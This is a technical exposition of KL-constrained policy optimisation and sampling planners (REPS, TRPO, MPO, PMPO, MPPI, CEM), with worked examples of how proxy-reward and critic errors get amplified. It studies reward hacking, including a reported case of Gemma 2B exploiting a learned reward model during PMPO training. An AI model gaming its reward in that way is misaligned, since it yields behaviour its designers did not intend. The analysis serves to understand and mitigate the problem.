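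TRPO limits only how much the policy's choice of actions changes within each state, while REPS also limits how much the distribution of visited states changes. Small changes in each state can add up over a trajectory. An average divergence of 0.01 per step comes to 1 nat over 100 steps, so an event that happened in 1% of the old policy's trajectories could happen in 65% of the new policy's.

TRPO also measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one. The best policy within such a limit multiplies each action's probability by c/(ν − r), where r is its reward and the constants c and ν depend on the budget. For a budget of 0.1, the exact solutions are:

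| Limit of 0.1 nats on | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(new \|\| old), as in REPS | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 1.85 |
| KL(old \|\| new), as in TRPO | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.63 |

TRPO's direction gives a higher proxy reward, but D becomes twice as likely as under REPS and the true reward falls below its starting value of 1.67. The gap between the two directions widens for rarer actions. If D had started at 0.01%, its maximum after one update would be 2.3% under KL(new || old) and 9.6% under KL(old || new). The maximum under KL(old || new) stays above 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%, however rare the action. The choice of direction matters less for small steps. At TRPO's usual budget of 0.01, an action that starts at 1% can reach 2.7% under KL(new || old) and 3.1% under KL(old || new).

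*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the improvement guarantee holds for either direction of the KL divergence because it depends on Pinsker's inequality. This inequality states that the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in either direction. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies it to TRPO's KL budget to bound the average total variation distance between the old and new policies. A budget of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.22, which would let an action's probability rise from 1% to 23%. The exact limit is 8% or 13%, depending on the direction. Pinsker's inequality is looser because it allows the same change in probability for common and rare actions.

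Newer methods often use the same KL direction as REPS but average over states as TRPO does. For example, *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) presents REPS as a limit on the average KL(new || old) over the states that the old policy visits. The solution multiplies the old action probabilities by exp(Q/η) in each state. This form has no stationarity constraint, so it needs a separate estimate of Q, as MPO does.

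## Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) replaces the observed rewards in REPS with a learned action-value function Q, so a robot can compare actions that it has never tried. Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted to combine two advantages that deep reinforcement-learning methods had offered separately. Methods such as TRPO needed little tuning, but they learned only from data that the current policy had just produced. Methods that learned Q from stored data needed far fewer trials but were hard to tune. (The abbreviation also stands for an unrelated way of training language-model agents, in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).)

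### One round of the algorithm

MPO keeps past trajectories in a replay buffer and holds a frozen copy of the current policy. A round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and add the new trajectories to the buffer.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps and improve the network that estimates Q.
3. For each state in the batch, sample several actions from the frozen policy and compute Q for each one.
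4. Adjust the temperature η to fit the KL budget ε.
5. Give each action the weight exp(Q/η), divided by the sum of the weights in its state.
6. Adjust the policy network to make the weighted actions more probable, within a second KL limit.

In the original version, steps 2 to 6 run 1,000 times, with one gradient step for each network and for η. The new policy then replaces the frozen copy.

Step 2 estimates the value of the current policy from trajectories that older policies produced. MPO does this with Retrace, which starts from the current estimate of Q and adds corrections based on the rewards that followed in the stored trajectory. Each correction shrinks if the current policy is less likely than the old one to have taken the stored actions. For example, if the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1, later corrections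 count for a fifth as much.

The E-step (steps 3 to 5) solves the same kind of problem as REPS, and the temperature again minimizes a dual function:

g(η) = ηε + η × average over states of log( average over actions of exp(Q(s, a)/η) ).

The logarithm in MPO's dual is applied to an average over the actions in a single state, whereas in REPS the average is over states and actions together. Adding a constant to every Q in a state therefore changes neither η nor the weights, so MPO needs no baseline V. The running example has only one state, so the two duals are the same and a budget of 0.1 gives the same weights as in REPS.

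### What changed from REPS, TRPO and PPO

REPS reweights states and actions together and scores each action by what the robot observed, usually only once. MPO keeps the distribution of states in the buffer and reweights only the actions within each state. The critic (the network that estimates Q) scores the actions, so MPO can compare many actions in the same state without moving the robot. Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider this comparison crucial because averaging over many actions greatly reduces the variance of the update.

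In exchange, MPO, like TRPO, does not control how often the new policy visits each state.

TRPO and its widely used simplification, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the policy network directly to increase the estimated return. They have no separate target distribution, so they have no M-step. They limit KL(old || new), whereas MPO's E-step limits KL(new || old). Abdolmaleki and colleagues also built a version of MPO in which the E-step trains a network, as TRPO does, and the M-step only copies it. In their tests, its final performance was only slightly below standard MPO's, but it learned more slowly, which they attribute to the tighter KL limit it needed.

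### The prior over parameters

Maximum a posteriori estimation adds the log prior probability of the policy's parameters, log p(θ), to the weighted maximum likelihood objective, so the fit also favours parameters that were plausible beforehand. MPO is named after this method.

The prior in MPO is a bell curve centred on the current parameters θᵢ. Its width in each direction depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. A change that barely affects behaviour costs little, and one that affects it a lot costs more. To second order, the logarithm of this prior equals −λ KL(old || new) plus a constant, where λ sets the strength of the prior. The M-step then maximizes

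E_q[log π(a|s)] − λ KL(old || new), averaged over states.

Since a good λ is hard to guess, MPO replaces the penalty with a limit on KL(old || new) and adjusts λ during training to enforce it.

With a separate probability for each action, the solution has a simple form. Collecting the terms in log π gives Σ (q + λ × old) log π, so the best policy is a mixture of the old policy and the target q:

new = (q + λ × old) / (1 + λ).

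In the running example, an M-step limit of 0.1 nats has no effect, since KL(old || q) is 0.08. With a limit of 0.01, the policy moves 31% of the way to q. D rises to 2.3% instead of 5.4%, but C also gets less than a third of the increase it would get under q.

### Why the spread collapses

For continuous actions, the policy is usually a Gaussian whose mean and covariance come from a neural network. As in episodic REPS, the E-step limit applies only to the weights, so the fitted Gaussian can still become too narrow. The policy may also change in states outside the batch, because the network generalizes. The M-step limits how far the policy itself can change.

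The direction of the KL limit also matters. Halving the standard deviation of a one-dimensional Gaussian gives a KL(old || new) of 0.81 nats but a KL(new || old) of only 0.32. The M-step limits KL(old || new), which restricts narrowing more. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that the limit made learning much more stable.

They also found it better to limit changes in the mean and the covariance separately, with KL limits of 0.1 and 0.0001. In one dimension, the mean can then move by up to 0.45 standard deviations per round, while the standard deviation can change by only about 1%, so halving it takes at least 70 rounds.

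This slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, the follow-up to the MPO paper, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) removed the cause by also fitting the mean and the covariance separately. One fit updates the mean while keeping the old covariance, and the other updates the covariance while keeping the old mean.

In the earlier example with pulls of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres and weights of 1, 2 and 5, the ordinary fit lowered the variance from 66.7 to 50 because it measures the spread around the new mean of 25. The separate fit measures the spread around the old mean of 20, which gives (1 × 100 + 2 × 0 + 5 × 100)/8 = 75. The variance rises because the good samples lie far from the old mean. Once the mean reaches the best action, the good samples lie close to it and the variance shrinks.

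The follow-up paper tested this on functions with a known optimum. With the separate fits, the spread first grew and then shrank around the optimum. With the ordinary fit, the spread shrank from the start and the search stopped too early, even with a larger initial spread and a KL limit.

### Results on simulated robots

The original experiments covered 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, physics simulations ranging from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran each task with 10 random seeds and kept almost all of MPO's settings fixed. MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average, or about a million time steps, to reach its best performance. PPO took about ten times as long on several tasks.

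The gap was similar on a parkour course for a simulated two-legged walker. MPO found a good policy in about 70,000 trajectories, while PPO needed about a million to find one that was no better. These counts do not measure computing time.

In the ablations, the researchers removed one part of MPO at a time. One version kept the critic and the many actions per state but replaced the automatic KL limits with a bonus for randomness. It performed well when the bonus was the right size, but that size differed between tasks. When it also used only one action per state, it became the worst of the methods that learned from stored data. The critic and the extra actions therefore seem to explain much of MPO's speed, while the KL limits made one setting work on all tasks.

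MPO was less impressive on five Atari games, which have discrete actions. It matched the best rival on Pong with 20.9 points, but scored 360.5 on Breakout, where the best rival scored 748, and 10,317 on Q*bert, below the human score of 13,455. Abdolmaleki and colleagues reused the KL settings from the robot tasks and presented the Atari experiment only as a proof of concept.

The follow-up version ran on 31 tasks with the same settings, using one graphics processor and one simulated robot to collect data. It was the only method in the comparison to solve all three parkour tasks. It also learned to make a humanoid stand up in a task with returns of around 4 million, far larger than in the other tasks. The KL budget lets the same settings work there because η scales with Q.

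Removing the KL limits made learning unstable and lowered the final score. On one humanoid task, the tightest limit on the mean, 0.001, gave the best result. On a parkour task, a limit that was too tight slowed learning, and one that was too loose reduced the final performance.

### How errors in Q affect the weights

The E-step treats Q as correct, so an overestimated value has the same effect on the weights as an error in the reward. MPO is more exposed to such errors than REPS because it scores actions that the robot may never have taken. If the buffer contains nothing similar, the Q-values for those actions are extrapolations.

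Errors in the proxy reward also carry over into Q, including its values for earlier decisions. Suppose action D, with its reward error of 6, becomes available 20 steps after some earlier choice. At a discount factor of 0.99, Q overestimates the earlier choice by 6 × 0.99²⁰ = 4.9 if the policy always goes on to take D, but by only 0.05 if it takes D 1% of the time. The error in Q therefore grows as the policy learns to exploit the reward.

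Errors in the critic also affect the E-step. Suppose every action in a state is equally good, and the critic's estimates have random errors with standard deviation s. With a KL budget of 0.1 nats and many sampled actions, the dual gives η = 2.24s, and the weighted average of the estimates is 0.45s above the true value. Because the temperature η is proportional to s, the E-step uses the full budget however small the errors are, even though the differences in Q are only noise.

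The overestimate can then compound, because the critic is trained on its own estimates of the next state's value. Those estimates average over actions from a policy that now gives more probability to overestimated actions. If every step added the same overestimate b, the total would approach 99b at a discount factor of 0.99.

All states share one temperature, so an error in one state affects the others. Take ten states with the starting probabilities of the running example. The critic values the actions correctly in nine of them, with D worth 0, and overestimates D in the tenth. With an average budget of 0.1 nats, the exact E-step gives:

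| Estimated value of D in the tenth state | Temperature | D in the tenth state | C in the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.84 | 0.4% | 36% |
| 6 | 1.93 | 8% | 35% |
| 20 | 4.74 | 32% | 25% |

In the last row, the higher temperature slows learning in the other states, where C would have risen to 36% without the error. It also partly protects the tenth state, where D would get more than 99% at the original temperature of 1.84. But the policy in the tenth state still moves by 0.87 nats, almost nine times the limit, because the limit applies to the average over states. The M-step limit is also an average and has the same weakness.

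New experience can correct the critic's errors but not errors in the proxy reward. When the robot tries an action the critic has overestimated, the worse-than-predicted result goes into the buffer and lowers the estimate.

Weights based on a poor estimate of Q may cause a large policy change in the wrong direction, according to the follow-up paper, and its experiments found that slow policy updates can be critical for reliable learning. Slow updates leave time to correct the critic, and random errors that change from one update to the next partly cancel. Persistent errors do not cancel, because they push the policy the same way each time.

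### V-MPO: state values instead of action values

*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) removed the action-value function. It learns only V(s) and uses the rewards that followed an action to estimate its advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy's average. This requires fresh trajectories from a recent policy. As in REPS, the weights form one distribution over all the state-action pairs in the batch. Song and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to use REPS with neural networks performed very poorly, and that V-MPO differs from REPS by adding an M-step limit and discarding the half of the batch with the lowest advantages.

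Discarding that half improved learning substantially, but it also changes the sample distribution a lot before any exponential weighting. In 100 draws from the running example's starting policy that include one D, the top half consists of 30 Bs, 19 Cs and the D, so D's share doubles to 2%. The retained half has a KL divergence of log 2 = 0.69 nats from the full batch. The E-step budget does not count this divergence, because V-MPO measures the budget from the samples that remain. The M-step therefore has to limit the actual change in the policy. Without the M-step limit, V-MPO learned poorly on a task in which a simulated humanoid with 56 joint motions had to use camera images to jump over gaps.

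Each advantage also depends on one sampled outcome, so V-MPO has the bias towards luck that MPO avoids.

V-MPO did especially well when one agent had to learn many tasks. Song and colleagues trained it on 57 Atari games with 24 different settings, and every run scored higher than the best run of IMPALA, a policy-gradient method whose settings were tuned during training. On the control tasks, the original MPO needed far less data, but V-MPO reached higher final scores.

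### Learning from accepted and rejected samples

A reward model or a human judge may reliably identify which answers are good but not how good they are. In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) adapted MPO to learn from labels that mark answers only as good or bad, a method they called preference-based MPO (PMPO).

The E-step target is proportional to the reference policy times the probability of success. Writing that probability as one minus the probability of failure gives the same target in terms of failures. The M-step can then learn from either kind of sample, and the combined objective is

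α × average of log π over accepted samples − (1 − α) × average of log π over rejected samples − β KL(reference || π).

The KL term is essential for learning from rejected samples. Without it, the policy would keep moving away from them at the expense of everything else, because −log π grows without limit as the probability of a bad action approaches zero. In control experiments, learning from rejected samples alone worked well only with β above 1, while the value of β hardly mattered when learning from accepted samples alone.

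To test PMPO, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues drew four actions per state, accepted the two with the highest Q and rejected the other two. PMPO matched or outperformed MPO on simulated control tasks. Rejected samples helped most in a robot block-stacking test with stored data that deliberately included many bad attempts. Training the policy to imitate all the data gave an average reward of 24. Adding the accepted samples alone raised it to 26, adding the rejected samples alone raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93.

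Accept-or-reject labels don't record the size of a score, which at first limits the effect of a very large reward error. In the running example, suppose each round accepts every action that scores above the policy's current average and refits the policy exactly, with no KL limit. The first round accepts B, C and D and raises the true reward from 1.67 to 2.34. The second accepts only C and D and raises it to 2.85. The average proxy reward is now 3.15, above C's score of 3, so the third round accepts only D and the true reward drops to zero.

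A milder version of this happened when the researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts against a learned reward model. Training on accepted and rejected answers together gave the fastest progress, but the model trained this way was also the quickest to exploit the reward model. Partway through training it developed a pathological behaviour, and it did worse when GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original model.

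### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used PMPO to train Dreamer 4, an agent that learns inside a neural network's simulation of its environment. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. Collecting diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Murphy reports that the data set contained 2,500 hours of people playing.

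Dreamer 4 trains in three phases. It first learns to predict video from actions, then to copy the human players and predict rewards. Finally, it generates imagined trajectories and improves its policy on them with PMPO, which uses only the sign of each advantage. Tasks with large returns therefore count no more than tasks with small ones, and the rewards don't need rescaling.

The KL term keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the human players. Hafner and colleagues reversed its direction to KL(π || reference), which strongly penalizes actions that the human players almost never took. The penalty matters because the rewards, values and imagined trajectories all come from learned networks, and no real play takes place during this phase to expose actions that the networks overvalue.

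### Flow and diffusion policies

Flow and diffusion policies can represent two separate good actions, such as steering left or right around an obstacle, which a single bell curve cannot. They do this by transforming random noise into an action over several steps. Researchers have trained them with MPO-style weights, but this becomes difficult with many motors. If a good action requires each of 20 motors to be in the better half of its range, and the policy is equally likely to choose either half for each motor independently, about one sample in a million will qualify. Nearly all the weight then falls on a few samples.

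*FLAG* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing only nearby actions. The flow policy maps each noise vector to an action, and FLAG samples small variations around that action. It weights these samples exponentially by Q plus a bonus for unlikely actions, takes their weighted average and trains the flow to produce that average from the same noise vector. Because the average covers only nearby actions, it does not combine a good left turn and a good right turn into an action that causes a collision.

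FLAG needed few samples. On a simulated dog-running task, it reached 62% of the maximum return with two samples per update and 69% with eight. Across four dog tasks it averaged 88% of the maximum, against 86% for the best rival, which trains by differentiating through every generation step. The uncertainty ranges overlap on several tasks, so this difference is less clear than FLAG's large lead over methods that sample from the whole action space. Shrinking the neighbourhood too far during training reduced the running score from 68% to 27%.

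As a policy becomes more certain, its sampled actions become more alike and their values of Q hardly differ, so comparing them locally and reweighting them gives little improvement. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* describes this problem for sampling methods in general, and instead uses the gradient of Q to steer a diffusion policy towards better actions. The critic can be very inaccurate early in training, so the method predicts a range of possible returns and discards the highest predictions before averaging, which makes overestimates less likely.

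Following the gradient of Q makes learning more sensitive to local errors in the critic. Kim and colleagues found that FLAG remained effective on hard tasks with a simpler and less accurate critic, whereas gradient-based methods were vulnerable to noise in the critic. They attribute this to FLAG's weighted average, which smooths out random errors in Q. Averaging does not remove an error shared by every action in the neighbourhood.

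## Sampling-based planners: path integral control and the cross-entropy method

MPO and its descendants train a policy in advance. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and the cross-entropy method (CEM) apply the same weighted fit while the robot is running. They need a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, which may be a physics simulator or a neural network trained on earlier trials. At every time step, the planner repeats this cycle:

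1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the model to search for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, such as the next 30 steps.
3. Carry out the first action only.
4. Shift the rest of the plan forward by one step and use it as the starting point for the next search.

Engineers call this model predictive control. If the gripper slips, the next search starts from the gripper's actual position, so replanning corrects for part of the model's error. The horizon stays short because a longer one makes the search harder and lets the model's errors grow over more steps.

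A planner only needs to choose an action for its current state, whereas a policy must specify one for every state that might arise. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* notes that planning avoids computing the best action for all states in advance, which is often impossible, but that each search must be fast enough to finish before the next action is due. If the designer changes the score, the planner's next action reflects the change, including any error in it.

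In planning papers, the objective is usually a cost to minimize. The cost is the negative of the return R, so the weight exp(−cost/η) is the same as the familiar exp(R/η). The planner usually fits a Gaussian over whole action sequences. For a simulated robot with six motors and a horizon of 30 steps, each sample contains 180 numbers.

### From path integrals to MPPI

Path integral control began in 2005, when Kappen showed that the solution to one class of control problems is an average. In these problems, the commands act linearly on the system, their cost is quadratic, and random disturbances enter through the same channel as the commands. The standard way to find the best controller is to solve the Bellman equation for J, the lowest expected cost from each state onwards. This equation is nonlinear and hard to solve. Substituting ψ = exp(−J) makes it linear, and the solution is

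ψ = E[exp(−S)],

an average over random trajectories. Here S is the cost of a trajectory in units of the temperature, including a correction for the commands already applied. The best command is the current one plus the average of the first random disturbance, with each trajectory weighted by exp(−S). A computer can estimate this by simulating noisy trajectories, without searching for the best one.

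The theory dictates the temperature, which must equal the noise variance times the coefficient of the control cost. In MPPI, the designer tunes it.

Noise can change the best plan. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* repeats Kappen's example of a spider that can cross a pond by a narrow bridge or walk around it. The spider should take the bridge when sober but walk around when drunk, because most of a drunk spider's random paths over the bridge end in the water and get almost no weight.

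In this theory, sampling from a better controller is also more efficient. If the trajectories come from the best controller, they all have the same weight, so the effective sample size equals the batch size. This is one reason to start each search from the previous plan.

In 2010, Theodorou and colleagues used the theory to build controllers for several robot tasks. These controllers replayed a fixed sequence of commands regardless of the state. Williams and colleagues later combined the exponential average with replanning and extended it to general dynamics, which gave MPPI. One search works as follows:

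1. Draw N action sequences by adding Gaussian noise to the current plan.
2. Simulate each sequence with the model and add up its costs.
3. Give each sequence the weight exp(−cost/η), divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. Take the weighted average of the sequences as the new plan.

Suppose three sampled plans steer 10 degrees left, straight ahead and 15 degrees right, with costs of 10, 12 and 20. At η = 2 their weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the new plan steers 7.2 degrees left.

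Standard MPPI keeps the amount of noise fixed and often runs only one round of sampling per time step. The simulations don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run thousands at once. The method uses only the cost of each sequence, so it also works when the model has no useful gradient, as when a robot's foot hits the ground.

### The cross-entropy method

CEM replaces the exponential weights with a ranking:

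1. Draw N action sequences from a bell curve.
2. Simulate them and rank them by cost.
3. Keep the elite set, often the best 10%.
4. Set the mean and the spread of the bell curve to those of the elite set.
5. Repeat from step 1 several times, then carry out the first action of the mean sequence.

With an elite set of two, the three steering plans above give a mean of 5 degrees left and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The best and second-best plans get equal weight, although the best has a lower cost.

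Step 4 minimizes the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the elite set to the bell curve. The method is named after the cross-entropy, the only part of that divergence that depends on the curve. The curve's spread usually shrinks each round as the search narrows to one region, so planners widen it again before the next time step.

Sampling-based planners can require a lot of computation for each action. Okada and Taniguchi (2019), in *Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used 500 sequences, 20 simulations of each and five rounds. With a horizon of 30 steps, that is 1.5 million predictions per action. Their early prototype took about 55 milliseconds per round, or about 275 milliseconds per action, which is too slow for a robot that acts 30 times a second.

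MPPI becomes random shooting as its temperature approaches zero, and CEM does so when its elite set contains only one sequence. Random shooting simulates many action sequences and picks the best one. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of action values in a sequence, whereas averaging uses many good samples at once.

### One fit, different weights

Okada and Taniguchi derived several planners as the same weighted average with different weights. In terms of cost, the weights are:

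| Method | Weight of a plan with cost J |
|---|---|
| MPPI | exp(−J/η) |
| CEM | 1 if J is below the elite threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Proportional CEM | (worst cost − J) / (worst cost − best cost) |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method | higher for better-ranked plans in the elite set, otherwise 0 |

Wagener, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control*, reached MPPI and CEM from a single objective. They choose a utility U(J) between 0 and 1 that falls as the cost rises, and maximize log E[U(J)] by mirror descent, the optimization method behind the analysis of REPS. A threshold utility gives CEM, an exponential one gives MPPI, and both follow the update

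new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × weighted average of the samples,

with a step size α of 1.

In the EM derivation, the utility is the probability of success, so the two planners differ only in what counts as success. For CEM, success means beating the threshold, so with exact averages a round cannot lower the chance of beating the current threshold. However, the threshold tightens as the elite set improves, which makes the objective slightly different in each round.

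Wang, So and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, connected the two planners by a continuous family. The exponential weights come from balancing the expected cost against the KL divergence from the sampling distribution. Wang, So and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Tsallis divergence, a generalization with an adjustable shape. The weight of a plan then becomes

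(1 − J/J₀)ᵏ if J is below the cutoff J₀, and 0 otherwise.

Costs are non-negative here, and k sets the shape of the weight function. At k = 0, every plan with cost below the cutoff J₀ has the same weight, which gives CEM. As k grows, with J₀ set to kη, the weight approaches exp(−J/η), the MPPI weight. At k = 1, the weight falls linearly with cost until it reaches zero at the cutoff. This matches reward-weighted regression with J₀ − J as the reward, except that plans above the cutoff get zero weight instead of a negative one.

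### Rewarding luck in a simulation

When the model is random, a plan can also score well in simulation by chance. Wang, So and colleagues used the curvature of each method's weights to measure whether it favours or avoids this variance. MPPI favours variance at every level of cost. The linear weights at k = 1 are neutral below the cutoff. CEM avoids variance in plans well below the threshold and favours it in plans that would otherwise miss the threshold.

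The earlier gamble shows how strong the second effect can be. In 100 draws split evenly between the gamble and the safe action, about ten gambles win and score 3, while every safe action scores 1. With a 10% elite set, CEM keeps only those ten wins. After one round, the policy goes from an even split to always gambling, and the expected return drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

Simulating each plan several times and averaging the costs before computing the weights removes most of this bias. Okada and Taniguchi compared the two methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the same learned model throughout and ten trials per setting. Averaging before weighting raised CEM's reward from 5,603 to 11,843 and MPPI's from 2,789 to 9,765. Their model was a set of five neural networks, so averaging also steered the planner away from plans for which the networks predicted different outcomes.

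### MPPI as an exact EM step

Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) proved in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation-Maximization* that MPPI is an EM iteration. The hidden variable is the action sequence, the observation is success, and the only parameter is the mean of the Gaussian from which actions are sampled. Because the noise stays fixed, the M-step has an exact solution, which is MPPI's weighted average.

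The improvement guarantee from EM therefore applies, so with exact averages, log E[exp(−J/η)] rises in every round until the mean reaches a point with zero gradient. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab also give a minimum gain. For a single action value and noise of standard deviation σ, moving the mean by a distance d raises the objective by at least d²/(2σ²), the KL divergence between the old and new bell curves. A move of one standard deviation therefore raises it by at least 0.5.

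Near a well-behaved local optimum, convergence is linear, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. For a one-dimensional action, that factor is the variance of the weighted samples divided by that of the original samples. For a quadratic cost ½bu², it equals η/(η + bσ²), so each round halves the distance when bσ² equals the temperature η. A lower temperature speeds up convergence but leaves fewer effective samples.

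These results assume exact averages. With N samples, the guarantee holds up to an error proportional to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The results also apply only to repeated rounds on one fixed planning problem. A moving robot faces a new problem at every step, a case that Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab leave open.

*Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, interprets MPPI as gradient descent on F = −η log E[exp(−J/η)]. MPPI's update equals a gradient step on F with a step size of 1, after multiplying the gradient by Σ/η, where Σ is the noise covariance. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix is called preconditioning.

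Their convergence condition for a step size of 1 requires the noise variance to be at least D²/12 in every direction, where D is the largest distance between two feasible action sequences. This is very demanding for long sequences. In their test with a simulated car, each of the 20 steering commands could range over 9.4 radians per second. If every combination were feasible, the condition would require a standard deviation of 12.2 radians per second, which is more than the range of a command.

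The EM proof doesn't require the variance condition. The preconditioned curvature of F is 1 minus a ratio of variances, so it can never exceed 1, and a step of size 1 can't overshoot. The variance condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. If the noise is too narrow, the search may still stay in a poor region or move very slowly.

The gradient view is still useful for choosing the step size and the number of rounds. In the car test, which used 1,024 samples per round and three random seeds, one update per time step gave an average cost of 26.14 and took 16.8 seconds. Five updates lowered the cost to 23.98 in 34.4 seconds, and ten lowered it only slightly further, to 23.85, in 47.8 seconds.

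Wagener and colleagues tested the step size on a real one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track. With a target speed of 9 metres per second and 1,920 samples, the standard step of 1 gave a lap time of 31.8 seconds and a step of 0.6 gave 32.8. With only 64 samples and a target of 11 metres per second, the smaller step was faster, at 30.3 seconds against 31.1. With a step of 1, the car wobbled, turned around at one point and crashed in one trial. A smaller step keeps part of the old plan, so a noisy average disturbs the car less.

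### Averaging two good routes

Both planners usually fit a single bell curve, so both have trouble when a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and could go around either side. Pacelli, Ratheesh and Theodorou (2026), in *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport*, explain that MPPI averages the two routes, while CEM tends to commit to one early because it selects elites, which limits exploration. CEM can also average the two routes in its first round, but repeated selection usually breaks the tie.

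When the robot is far from the obstacle, a plan that points between the two routes can be reasonable because it keeps both open, and the path integral solution itself delays the choice until the robot is closer. The plan becomes dangerous when the robot is near the obstacle and the average still points straight ahead.

Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab compared a single Gaussian with a mixture of two on a simulated car driving among obstacles. With one round per action, the planner rejected 56% of the single Gaussian's samples as infeasible and 51% of the mixture's. With five rounds, it rejected 45.7% and 46.1%, so adding rounds helped at least as much as adding a second Gaussian. The mixture had a clearer advantage when the researchers enlarged an obstacle after both planners had begun to favour the right-hand route. The mixture still had some probability on the left-hand route and switched to it,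 while the single Gaussian stayed on the right.

Okada and Taniguchi fitted a mixture of five Gaussians, which outperformed CEM's single Gaussian on all four of their simulated locomotion tasks. Adding more Gaussians eventually made the results worse, because each one then had too few samples.

### Comparisons on simulated robots

Wang, So and colleagues compared MPPI, CEM and their own Tsallis planner on five simulated systems, after tuning each method's settings. The table gives the average results when each planner samples from a single Gaussian. Results for the first three tasks are costs, so lower is better, and results for the last two are rewards.

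| Task | MPPI | CEM | Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point among obstacles (cost) | 30,024 | 34,618 | 28,715 |
| Flying a quadcopter through a forest (cost) | 15,266 | 15,757 | 14,673 |
| Reaching around obstacles with a robot arm (cost) | 64.2 | 66.4 | 57.4 |
| Walking on four legs (reward) | 529 | 653 | 693 |
| Walking as a humanoid (reward) | 424 | 661 | 899 |

MPPI beat CEM on the first three tasks but did worse on the two walking tasks. The differences on the quadcopter and the arm were much smaller than the standard deviations. On the humanoid, the standard deviations were 234 for MPPI, 209 for CEM and 80 for the Tsallis planner. The Tsallis planner's lead comes partly from its design, since its weights can come close to those of MPPI or CEM and it has an extra parameter to tune.

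The ranking differs in other experiments. In Okada and Taniguchi's tests, which used learned models, MPPI beat CEM on the four-legged walker but not on the other three tasks. Differences in the model, the noise and the normalization of costs may matter as much as the choice of weights.

### One plan that looks too good

A reward error can make a bad plan look very cheap, and so can a model that wrongly predicts that a robot arm can pass through a table. Suppose that a planner draws 1,000 plans, of which 999 have the same cost and one has a lower cost because of such an error. In MPPI, the faulty plan's share of the weight depends on its lead d, measured in temperatures:

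share = exp(d) / (999 + exp(d)).

CEM with an elite set of 100 gives the plan 1/100 of the weight, whatever its lead.

| Lead in temperatures | Share in MPPI | Share in CEM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2.3 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 13% | 1% |
| 6.9 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

In MPPI, a cost lead of log 999, or about 6.9 temperatures, over the next-best plan is enough for the faulty plan to outweigh all the others together, even if the others differ in cost. When the lead is below 2.3 temperatures, CEM gives the faulty plan more weight than MPPI does, because CEM weights every member of the elite set equally.

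Larger batches help MPPI only slowly. For one sample to outweigh all the others combined, its cost must be lower than theirs by 4.1 times the temperature with 64 samples and 9.2 times with 10,000. A larger batch is also more likely to contain a faulty plan.

Normalizing the scores does not solve the problem. Okada and Taniguchi's version of MPPI rescales the scores in each batch to between 0 and 1 and uses a temperature of 0.1, so the best plan's score exceeds the worst's by at most 10 times the temperature. But if a faulty plan scores far above all the others, rescaling pushes the others close to 0, and the faulty plan gets up to 96% of the weight in a batch of 1,000.

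CEM limits only the influence of individual samples within a single round. With a 10% elite set, selection multiplies a sample's weight by at most 10, so an error that affects 0.1% of the plans can affect at most 1% of the elite set. If 10% of the plans share the error, they can fill the entire elite set. Keeping the top 10% allows a KL divergence of up to log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per round, 23 times the budget of 0.1 in the earlier examples.

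### CEM on the running example

With exact averages and a 10% elite set, the first round keeps every sample of D, which make up 1% of all samples, and fills the other 9% with samples of C. The new policy chooses C with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1.

| Round | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.30 | 2.70 |
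| 2 | 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 0 |

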